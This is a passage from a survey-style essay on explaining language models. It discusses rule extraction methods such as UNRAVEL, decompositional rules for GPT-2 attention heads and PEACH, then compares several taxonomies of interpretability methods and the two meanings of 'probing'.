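The other bag-of-words work that Binder and colleagues exclude is by Ramon and colleagues (2020). Most words occur in only a few texts, so a rule that names one of them covers very few texts. Ramon and colleagues therefore replace individual words with metafeatures, each of which stands for a group of words. For example, a single metafeature might stand for "soup", "curry" and "noodles", so that one condition replaces three, but the reader has to know what the group contains. Binder and colleagues replace words with linguistic categories for the same reason, and Gajcin and colleagues' concepts have a similar purpose.

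Binder and colleagues leave out general rule-based methods and refer to Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey of explainable AI for them. They also take their terms from this survey, including the distinction between pedagogical and decompositional extraction. TREPAN is one such general method, and Sushil and colleagues describe two others. Thrun's 1993 method starts with the input values of a known example and widens them into intervals within which the classification stays correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) learn sets of rules from a model's inputs and predictions, and optimise them for readability and for how much of the model they explain.

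These methods work best when each input has a meaning of its own. Readers can understand a condition like "age between 60 and 75", but not one like "the 212th number of the embedding is between 0.1 and 0.3".

### Why exclusion makes sense

A bag-of-words classifier can't tell "the fish was good, not the soup" from "the soup was good, not the fish", but BERT can. Testing an explanation method only on bag-of-words classifiers therefore doesn't show whether it can account for this ability.

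The 2018 method also can't be applied to BERT without changes. It assigns one gradient to each word because each word has one input number, but in BERT a word has hundreds, none of which has a known meaning. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) describe this limitation of their earlier work in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*.

### Bag-of-words models and bag-of-words explanations

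Both arguments concern models that receive a bag-of-words. An explanation can ignore word order even when the model reads words in order, and Binder and colleagues include several works with explanations like this. LIME gives each distinct word one weight wherever it occurs. Most anchors for sentences list words that must be present, without specifying their positions.

| | Explanation without word order or grammar | Explanation with word order or grammar |
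|---|---|---|
| **Model ignores word order** | Sushil and colleagues, 2018; Ramon and colleagues | nothing to explain |
| **Model uses word order** | LIME; most anchors; Binder and colleagues' rules with single words | Sushil and colleagues, 2020; Binder and colleagues' rules with relations |

Leaving out the experiments in the first row is reasonable, because high fidelity to a bag-of-words network is not evidence about BERT. This reason doesn't apply to explanations that use a bag-of-words, since their fidelity to a language model can be measured like that of any other explanation.

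Binder and colleagues' results show that such explanations can do well. Their lists of single words use even less context than a bag-of-words, because they leave out the rest of the sentence. Yet the lists had higher fidelity than linguistic categories with relations, mostly because their precision was 12 to 25 points higher. Their recall was slightly lower for the restaurant reviews and higher for the laptop reviews.

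This result depends on the task. Aspect terms and sentiment terms are mostly words that reviewers use repeatedly in the same way. A word list would do much worse at deciding which dish an opinion refers to.

### From words to skip-grams

The 2020 method, called UNRAVEL, explains LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in order and receive embeddings as input. It combines the gradients for a word's embedding into a single score:

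importance of a word = Σ eₙ × gₙ

Here eₙ is the nth number in the word's embedding and gₙ is its gradient. If a word had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradients (0.5, 0.25), its importance would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Sushil and colleagues chose this formula over two alternatives because it was best at finding the words that determined the labels in artificial data.

UNRAVEL then scores skip-grams, sequences of up to four words that may leave out up to two words in between. For example, "no infection" matches "no signs of infection". A skip-gram's score is the average of its words' scores, so if "no" scored 0.25 and "infection" 0.75, "no infection" would score 0.5. The program keeps 5,000 skip-grams, converts their scores into five levels from strongly negative to strongly positive, and learns a list of rules from them.

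This time, the rules came from the training texts and had to predict the network's labels for unseen texts. The main task was to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection, in medical records. Sushil and colleagues also made artificial records by combining real sentences according to a known rule. Under this rule, a record counts as septic if it mentions an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without negating them.

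The table shows fidelity as macro-averaged F1, with the number of rules in brackets. The second column is for rules that only check whether a skip-gram is present.

| Texts | UNRAVEL | Presence of skip-grams | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records, four networks | 98.2–99.97% (2–49) | 75.7–84.3% (26–63) | – |
| Real records with discharge notes | 97.9% (16) | 61.7% (825) | out of memory |
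| Real records without discharge notes | 77.3% (196) | no result after several weeks | out of memory |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.2% (87) | no result after several weeks | 70.3% (10) |

The rules for the discharge notes revealed a weakness in the classifier. The first rule labels a record septic if the skip-gram "sepsis major surgical" has a strongly positive score. The network was largely finding notes that already named the diagnosis, which would make it useless for early warning. A developer could remove these mentions and retrain the network.

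A rule about the presence of single words may explain little. For the film reviews, the anchors included "the" for negative reviews and "a" for positive ones. UNRAVEL's rules are more plausible. One labels a review negative if "dull" has a strongly positive score and nine other expressions, such as "worst" and "stupid", are absent. The comparison is uneven, though, because UNRAVEL used 87 rules and Anchors used 10.

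Sushil and colleagues attribute UNRAVEL's high fidelity to the information that gradients provide about the network. But some of it probably arises because the scores, as in the 2018 method, are calculated for the class that the network has already predicted, so they can reveal that prediction. Rules that only check for presence don't have this advantage. Calculating every score for one fixed class, such as "septic", would show how much of the difference in fidelity remains without it.

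It is also unclear how much the word order in the skip-grams contributes. On the artificial records, a version of UNRAVEL with single words reached 97.2 to 99.97 percent, never more than about one point below the skip-grams. But the scores for single words include some context, since the score for "infection" can change when "no" comes before it. The results are therefore weaker support for bag-of-words explanations than they appear. Sushil and colleagues prefer skip-grams mainly because "no infection" shows the reader what the negation applies to.

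The LSTMs were trained as classifiers without first learning to predict words, so they are not strictly language models. But Binder and colleagues count the recurrent networks in *Anchors* as language models. By that standard, UNRAVEL belongs in their comparison, where it would be the only global rule-based method apart from their own. They cite the 2018 paper but not the UNRAVEL paper. Their claim to be first still holds, because UNRAVEL labels whole texts and its conditions contain no grammatical relations.

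UNRAVEL doesn't fit category B perfectly either, because that category is for pedagogical rules and UNRAVEL also uses gradients. In Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's terms, it is eclectic, a type that the three families don't include.

### Rules from the weights of GPT-2

Binder and colleagues support their objection to decompositional extraction with a comparative study from 2012, six years before BERT. They did not try the approach themselves.

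In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They used features from sparse autoencoders rather than individual units, with one autoencoder for a head's input and another for its output.

The aim is to find out which input features make an output feature active. An attention head does two things: it decides which earlier tokens to draw on, and it passes on information from them. Each has its own score:

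attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here q is a feature of the current token, and k is a feature of that token or an earlier one. The vectors d_q and d_k are the directions of these features, u is the direction of the output feature, and the three matrices W are trained weights of the attention head. A high attention score means a token with feature q attends strongly to tokens with feature k. A high value score means attending to a token with feature k makes the output feature more active. Neither formula uses the input text, so the scores are the same for every prompt.

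The scores lead to three types of rule:

- A **skip-gram rule** applies when both scores are high. One output feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier in the text.
- An **absence rule** applies when a token attracts attention but has a negative value score. Another feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
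- A **counting rule** depends on how often something occurs. A third feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules are possible because a head's attention weights always sum to 1, so tokens compete for attention. Suppose "://" has a value of 1, the other tokens have a value of 0, and "://" attracts four times as much attention as all of them together. It then receives 4/5 of the attention, and the output is 0.8. If the text also contains "twitter", with a value of −0.1 and twice as much attention as "://", the shares become 4/13 for "://" and 8/13 for "twitter". The output falls to 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25. In GPT-2, the value score of "twitter" for this feature is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" lowers the output mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

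Counting works in a similar way. If one word has a value of 1, another has a value of −1, and both receive equal attention, m copies of the first and n copies of the second produce an output of (m − n) / (m + n). The feature is active when m = 3 and n = 2, which gives an output of 0.2, but off when m = 2 and n = 3, which gives −0.2.

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues therefore took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by score or by effect on a small set of texts. An output feature counts as active if at least one of its top-ranked pairs occurs in the text.

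About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most of the features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the fit was worse. The test was rather easy, however, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most from random texts that did not activate it. Few random texts contain "If" followed by "then", so the test would seldom reveal that a rule applies too widely.

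Absence rules were common. Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor like "twitter" for most features, and more often in higher layers. They give the first-layer share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Between 5 and 25 percent of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor. When they added distractors to the beginning of texts, the first-layer features became less active with each copy.

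These exceptions are the best argument for looking inside the network. Someone who studies a feature by reading the texts that activate it sees many web addresses but no sign that "twitter" switches it off. Pedagogical extraction could also miss the exception if the test texts rarely contain it.

### How much of the objection remains

The work on GPT-2 shows that researchers can derive readable rules from the weights of a transformer. It also provides global rules about a model's internal states, a category with no examples among the works Binder and colleagues cite. Such rules are possible because features with a recognisable meaning can serve as readable conditions.

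The objection still looks right for the model as a whole. Each of the 144 heads has an autoencoder with 2,048 output features, so there are 294,912 features in total. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads of a small model would need more than 29 million rules. Even if most of the features were never active, there would still be far more rules than the 9,770 in Binder and colleagues' largest set.

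Chaining the rules across layers makes them even harder to read. In the first layer, the input features correspond to tokens, so an "If … then" rule is readable as it stands. In the second layer, the conditions refer to features that depend on first-layer rules. If each of the two features in a second-layer rule stood for 100 first-layer rules, replacing them with tokens would produce 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations.

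The rules also don't cover the model's prediction of the next word or the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Each condition refers to one feature per token, although attention can depend on several at once, such as a word's meaning and its position. The output features still have no formal description, so people have to work out what they mean from examples.

Decompositional rules are therefore feasible for parts of a language model, which may be enough for some purposes. A developer who finds that one feature affects a model's treatment of women could use the rules to learn what activates it, including the exceptions. An auditor who needs a complete account of the model's labels still has to use pedagogical rules. Friedman and colleagues mention concurrent work by Kamath and colleagues, who explain attention between features one prompt at a time. Their method avoids the long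 list of rules but doesn't provide a global description.

### PEACH: a decision tree on embeddings

In *PEACH* (2024), Cao, Han and Chung combine parts of all three families. They fine-tune a language model to classify texts and take one embedding for each text, from a marker that BERT places at the start. They then group the 768 numbers in this embedding, for example by how strongly they correlate, and average each group. A decision tree uses these averages to predict the text's class.

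A condition such as "the average of group 12 is above 0.4" is meaningless to a reader, so PEACH displays each node of the tree as a word cloud of the 100 most characteristic words in the texts that pass through it. In a tree for film reviews, the clouds contain words such as "funny", "romantic" and "documentary". These words describe the texts that reach a node, not the condition the tree checks, so a reader can't use them to predict which branch a new review will take.

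In the human evaluation, 26 judges compared PEACH with LIME and Anchors and chose the explanation they trusted more. They preferred PEACH in at least 84 percent of cases on each of the four datasets. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the judges did not have to predict what the model would do.

Cao and colleagues describe the trees as faithful to the model's reasoning, but their main results compare accuracy on the true labels rather than measure fidelity. The gap between the two accuracies does set an upper limit on fidelity. In classifying questions by type, BERT was correct on 87.0 percent and the tree built on its embeddings on 97.8 percent. If these figures are right, the two must disagree on at least 10.8 percent of the questions. On 20 Newsgroups, from which Sushil and colleagues took their four subjects, ELMo reached 53.7 percent and its tree 16.4 percent, so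 they disagree on at least 37 percent of the messages.

PEACH is best understood as a probe in the form of a tree. It predicts the text's class, so it belongs in the first family only if that family includes properties outside linguistics. Even with perfect fidelity, the tree would replace only the last and simplest part of the model, the step from the final embedding to the label. The layers that produce the embedding would remain unexplained.

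### Readable classifiers with features from a language model

A language model can also supply the features for a classifier that people can read. Suppose a restaurant wants to find reviews that need a reply. For each review, it asks a language model three questions: whether the customer complains about the food, whether they mention illness, and whether they ask for a refund. A short decision tree then uses the answers to decide whether the review needs a reply. For example, the tree might select reviews that mention illness, and those that both complain about the food and ask for a refund.

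This resembles Gajcin and colleagues' rules about concepts, but those rules approximate the decisions of a separate judge model and can differ from them. Here the tree itself makes the decision. At least for the last step, this meets Rudin's demand for a readable model instead of a black box explained afterwards.

The answers come from a model that remains opaque. If it is right about each question 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all three correctly for about 86 percent of reviews (0.95³). The tree would show that a review needed a reply because it mentioned illness, but not why the model classified "I was sick of waiting" as a mention of illness.

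Such a classifier therefore falls outside a scheme for explaining language models, even though it contains a language model. It explains the restaurant's decision, not the three answers. Producing those answers is an ordinary classification task for a language model, so probes, surrogate rules and attributions all apply to them.

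## Other ways to classify the same methods

Methods such as UNRAVEL and PEACH do not fit neatly into any one of Binder and colleagues' three families. Most surveys of the field classify methods in various other ways. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the field has no universal taxonomy and that its usual categories overlap.

### One prediction or the whole model

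*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classifies 50 papers from seven years of language processing conferences by whether their explanations are local or global, and by whether their methods are post-hoc or self-explaining. A self-explaining method produces its explanation as part of making the prediction.

| | Local | Global |
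|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining | 35 papers | 1 paper |
| Post-hoc | 11 papers | 3 papers |

General surveys of explainable AI already used both distinctions. Danilevsky and colleagues wrote for end users who want to know how a model arrived at a result, so they left out work on understanding a model's behaviour in general. That is why the table has no probes and, they say, few papers on global explanations.

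The distinction between self-explaining and post-hoc methods is not always clear. Attention weights count as self-explaining because the model computes them while making its prediction, whether or not they explain that prediction. Gradients fall into both categories.

Danilevsky and colleagues also divide the papers by technique. Of the 50 papers, 29 score features and 8 use surrogates. Another 7 produce rules, trees or programs, 3 show similar examples, and 3 show the steps that led to the answer. Anchors fits both the surrogate and rule groups, because it approximates the model near one input and expresses the result as a rule.

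### The kind of model

Zhao and colleagues divide methods by whether people adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning or by prompting. They chose this division because the two kinds of model raise different questions. For a fine-tuned model, researchers want to know what it learned in pre-training and what fine-tuning added. For a prompted model, they want to know how it applies its existing knowledge to the prompt and, if it is a chat assistant, how it learned to hold a conversation.

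Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuned models as typically having up to one billion parameters. But their section on these models includes influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected a prediction. Anthropic has applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The same section covers the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning applied to BERT without fine-tuning it.

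Palikhe and colleagues divide methods by the model's architecture, which can be encoder-only (such as BERT), decoder-only (such as GPT) or encoder-decoder (such as T5). Encoder-decoder models read one text and generate another, such as a translation.

One overview divides explanation methods by model architecture, on the grounds that each architecture processes information differently and so needs its own methods. It also offers this division as a guide to choosing a method. However, the same techniques recur across architectures. The overview lists TransSHAP for BERT, Progressive Inference for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and TextGenSHAP for T5, and all three are attribution methods.

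Palikhe and colleagues also label each method as local or global, and they changed two of these labels between versions of their survey. For example, they listed ACDC as local in June 2025 and as global in September. ACDC finds the parts of a network that matter for one task by removing connections and measuring the loss in performance. Neither label fits well, because a task covers more than one prediction but much less than everything a model does.

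### Behaviour, representations and algorithms

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, take their division from the history of psychology. In the 1950s, behaviourists explained what people do in terms of stimulus and response, without referring to mental states. This approach could not account for how people learn language or solve problems, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar see a similar change in research on neural networks, and they distinguish three kinds of work:

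- **Behavioural explanation** relates a model's inputs to its outputs.
- **Semantic interpretation** identifies the properties that a model represents and uses.
- **Algorithmic interpretation** identifies the operations that a model performs on its representations.

If a model labels the review "The fish was good!" as positive, a behavioural explanation might be that it no longer does so when "good" is removed. A semantic explanation might be that the embedding of "fish" encodes the word's role as the subject. An algorithmic explanation might trace how an attention head moves information from "good" to the position where the model produces its label.

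They separate the last two because the term "mechanistic interpretability", which usually means reverse-engineering a network, is unclear. It clearly covers the study of a model's algorithms, but it is less clear whether it covers probes, for which researchers choose in advance which property to look for. Davies and Khakzar also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels: a system's goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical implementation. They split the second level into representations and algorithms.

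The division depends on what researchers want to explain, not on the access they need, so saliency maps count as behavioural even though they require access to the network. Circuit tracing falls into both of the other categories, because researchers first have to find meaningful features and then work out how they interact.

### The internal unit that carries an effect

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, classify methods by the part of the network they examine. They call this part a mediator, because the input affects the output through it. A researcher can measure a mediator's importance by changing it and recording the difference in the output, known as the indirect effect:

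IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a certain word. z₁ is the mediator's normal value, and z₂ is the value the researcher substitutes. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If replacing the model's Texas features with California ones reduces that probability to 0.1, the indirect effect is 0.7.

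The table gives the main trade-offs, with counts for the smaller BERT.

| Mediator | Number | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 12 | researchers can easily test all of them | each layer encodes many things at once |
| Attention head | 144 | can capture relations between tokens | most heads have several functions, and others may compensate if one is removed |
| Feed-forward neuron | 36,864 | small, and researchers can still test each one | many neurons respond to unrelated things |
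| Direction | infinite | often corresponds to a single concept | researchers must train an extra component to find it |

Mueller and colleagues also distinguish ways of searching for mediators. Researchers can test each neuron in turn, but there are infinitely many directions, so they train a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find directions to test.

Mueller and colleagues aim to make studies comparable. They say most researchers devise their own evaluations and share no theory, which makes it hard to tell which techniques are better. Measuring indirect effects gives researchers a common test.

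This approach mostly leaves out methods that relate inputs to outputs. Mueller and colleagues discuss Anchors, LIME and SHAP only as history, but consider them useful for suggesting which concepts in the input affect a model. They write that the rule extraction of the 1990s became less common because larger networks encoded more rules than people could read, so researchers turned to visualisation in the 2000s.

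The classification by mediator type places the structural probe under full layers because the probe receives a layer's whole embedding. But the probe needs only a small part of the embedding space, so it would fit equally well under subspaces, another mediator type.

### The people who use the explanation

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) starts from why people want explanations. Developers want to improve their models, and businesses need to justify decisions and comply with the law. Scientists use language models to study human behaviour, and society has an interest in fairness and safety.

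Different users need different explanation methods. A doctor who uses a model to assess a patient needs a local explanation, while a scientist looking for general patterns needs a global one. A regulator would prefer a method that works without access to a model's internals, but a developer who wants to correct a fact stored in a model needs that access.

Calderon and Reichart connect these needs to seven groups of methods: attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability, diagnostic sets, counterfactuals, explanations in ordinary language, and self-explaining models. A diagnostic set is a collection of test texts for one ability or bias. A counterfactual is a text with one deliberate change, such as changing the writer's gender, used to test whether that change affects the prediction. For each group, Calderon and Reichart record what the methods explain, whether they are local or global,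 when they produce the explanation, what access to the model they need, and how they present the result.

To see which explanation methods people use in practice, one study collected over 14,000 papers and used a language model to select and label about 2,000 relevant ones. The model's labels matched those of experts more than 90 percent of the time. Researchers outside language processing rarely explained models' internal components. They often used LIME and SHAP, and nearly half of their papers used explanations in ordinary language.

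This confirms that different groups use different methods, but not that the methods meet each group's needs. Calderon and Reichart suggest that LIME and SHAP are popular because their software is easy to use.

### Surveys from 2026

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies explanations by whether they attribute a model's behaviour to features of the input, knowledge inside the model, or the training examples. Binder and colleagues cite no work of the last kind, which could show which fine-tuning reviews led BERT to label "fish" as an aspect term.

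*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* sorts methods into four groups: attention, gradients, feature attribution and examples. The first three overlap heavily, and Calderon and Reichart treat all three as attribution.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers only models that are readable by design. It sorts them by five design principles, including alignment with human concepts and division into separate modules. It reports that recent large models of this kind remain competitive, which weakens Binder and colleagues' reason for choosing a post-hoc method. If such a model is competitive on a company's task, the company may not need to explain an opaque one.

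*From Models to Systems* argues that explaining a single model is no longer enough when the model is part of an agent that uses tools. Suppose an agent reads a restaurant's reviews, checks a supplier's prices and orders different fish. Explaining how it classified the reviews would not explain the order, which also depended on the prices.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, organises much of its material by findings about language instead of by method. Its topics include how grammatical knowledge develops during training and whether different tasks share the same circuits. It also explains what each method can prove. Vocabulary projection, for example, converts a layer's embedding into predicted words. This can show at which layer a model begins to favour a plural verb, but not whether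 that layer is necessary for the choice.

### Six methods in eight schemes

The next table classifies six methods under each scheme that is broad enough to compare. Bold entries come directly from the paper that proposed the scheme, though some are for SHAP in general rather than TransSHAP. The other entries follow from that paper's definitions. For the two schemes based on the kind of model, each entry reflects a model on which researchers have used the method.

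| Scheme | Structural probe | Anchors | Binder and colleagues' rules | TransSHAP | Circuit tracing | GloVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three families | **A** | **B** | A and B | **C** | C | B |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | outside the scope | local, post-hoc | global, post-hoc | local, post-hoc | local, post-hoc | global, post-hoc |
| Zhao and colleagues | **fine-tuned** | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | **fine-tuned** | prompted | both |
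| Palikhe and colleagues | encoder-only | encoder-only | encoder-only | **encoder-only** | decoder-only | decoder-only |
| Davies and Khakzar | semantic | behavioural | behavioural | behavioural | algorithmic | behavioural |
| Mueller and colleagues | **full layer** | **no mediator** | no mediator | **no mediator** | directions | no mediator |
| Calderon and Reichart | probing | attribution | no place | **attribution** | mechanistic interpretability | no place |
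| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | knowledge in the model | input features | input features | input features | knowledge in the model | no clear place |

GloVE fits both of Zhao and colleagues' categories because the models it explains, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, are fine-tuned for one task and receive their input as a prompt.

Binder and colleagues put Anchors and TransSHAP in different families because only Anchors produces rules. None of the seven other schemes separates the two. None of these schemes uses the form of an explanation as a main criterion, although Danilevsky and colleagues include it in their list of techniques.

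TransSHAP and circuit tracing both belong to category C, but six of the seven other schemes separate them. Two do so only because researchers have applied the methods to different kinds of model. The other four do so because TransSHAP scores the words of the input, while circuit tracing follows the computation inside the model. The seventh scheme, by Danilevsky and colleagues, keeps them together because both explain one prediction after the model has made it.

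Other schemes also divide category B. Danilevsky and colleagues' scheme separates Anchors, which is local, from the two global methods. Palikhe and colleagues' scheme separates Binder and colleagues' rules from GloVE, although both learn global rules from a model's outputs and could work with either architecture.

### Four tests of a classification

A good classification should put every method in exactly one class. Methods in the same class should need the same kind of evidence, so researchers can compare them. A newcomer should also be able to use the classification to choose a method.

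None of the schemes puts every method in exactly one category. The table shows how each scheme does on the other tests and what it is most useful for.

| Scheme | Methods placed | Same evidence within a class | Helps a newcomer choose | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 5 of 6 | partly | partly | comparing explanations of predictions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 of 6 | no | a little | seeing how research questions changed after BERT |
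| Palikhe and colleagues | 6 of 6 | no | a little | finding earlier work on a similar model |
| Davies and Khakzar | 6 of 6 | mostly | partly | deciding what kind of claim a study makes |
| Mueller and colleagues | 2 of 6 | yes | yes, for work inside a model | planning interventions |
| Calderon and Reichart | 4 of 6 | mostly | yes | matching methods to users |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | 5 of 6 | no | a little | separating the effects of input, model and training data |

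Palikhe and colleagues' encoder-only class includes methods that were evaluated with different kinds of evidence. Hewitt and Manning compared the structural probe's trees with linguists' trees, and Kokalj and colleagues asked people which of several charts they preferred. These results can't show which method is better, because the methods make different claims.

Davies and Khakzar's classes are more useful here. Anchors, TransSHAP and global rules all describe how outputs depend on inputs, so researchers can test them by changing the input. Mueller and colleagues go further and use the same measure for every mediator. But a larger indirect effect doesn't always mean a better explanation, because replacing a whole layer changes much more than replacing one neuron.

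The field has lacked common standards since at least 2020, when Danilevsky and colleagues listed missing formal definitions among its main gaps. *Position* (2026) reports a survey in which a language model sorted papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because explainability had no formal definition, the survey could only record whether a paper claimed to study it. Unless researchers agree on what counts as an explanation, no classification can ensure that methods in the same class face the same tests.

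Access to a model often matters more than its architecture when choosing an explanation method. Suppose a restaurant uses a closed decoder-only model and wants to know why it classified a review as negative. Palikhe and colleagues' June 2025 survey lists eight methods for decoder-only models and marks five as needing only external access, so the restaurant could rule out the other three. The September version of the survey omits these access labels.

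Using Calderon and Reichart's properties, the restaurant would choose counterfactuals or attribution methods that change the input. Their scheme works less well for an auditor who wants a global account of a closed model, because it would lead the auditor to diagnostic sets and counterfactuals but not to rule extraction, which Binder and colleagues developed for this purpose.

### Two meanings of "probing"

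Searching for methods by name can also lead a newcomer to the wrong family. The *KR 2024 Tutorial* (2024) on how to "probe" language models teaches participants to query a model and extract rules, decision trees or automata from the answers, not to train classifiers on embeddings. An automaton is a set of states with instructions for moving between them as each input symbol arrives.

This use of the word comes from research on exact learning, a framework by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. A learner tries to identify an unknown rule by asking a teacher two kinds of question:

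- A **membership query** asks whether a particular example satisfies the rule.
- An **equivalence query** asks whether the learner's current hypothesis is correct. If not, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

A language model acting as the teacher can answer membership queries by labelling texts, but it can't confirm that a hypothesis matches its behaviour on every text. The learner therefore has to look for counterexamples, for instance by testing random texts.

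Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a guarantee for such random tests. If a set of rules disagrees with the model on at least 5 percent of texts, the probability that they agree on all of n random texts is at most 0.95ⁿ. For 59 texts this is about 0.049, so if the rules and the model agree on all 59, the learner can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 5 percent. The guarantee covers only texts from the same source as the sample. It also applies only when the learner tests one finished set of rules, and checking many candidates would require more texts.

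*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extracted decision trees from BERT-based models with guarantees of this kind. The trees revealed gender bias about occupations and showed which occupations it affected most.

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) extracts Horn rules, in which one or more conditions lead to a single conclusion. Binder and colleagues' rules have the same form. In 1992, Angluin and colleagues published an algorithm for learning such rules, but it may never finish if Horn rules cannot fully express what the model has learned. The 2023 paper adapts the algorithm to handle this case.

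| | Probing embeddings | Probing by queries |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers examine | embeddings | answers to chosen inputs |
| Labels come from | people or linguistic tools | the model |
| Result | a classifier for a property | rules, a tree or an automaton |
| Family | A | B |

Some query-based methods also use the network's internal states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* presents one that answers equivalence queries with the help of a simplified version of those states. Like UNRAVEL, this method is eclectic rather than purely pedagogical.

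Researchers also use the word "probing" in other ways, which adds to the confusion. Davies and Khakzar call all classifier-based probing "structural probing", although Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is one specific method. Calderon and Reichart also call diagnostic sets "probing sets". Zhao and colleagues describe "parameter-free probing", which can mean checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. This test uses neither a classifier nor extracted rules, so it belongs to neither family A nor family B.
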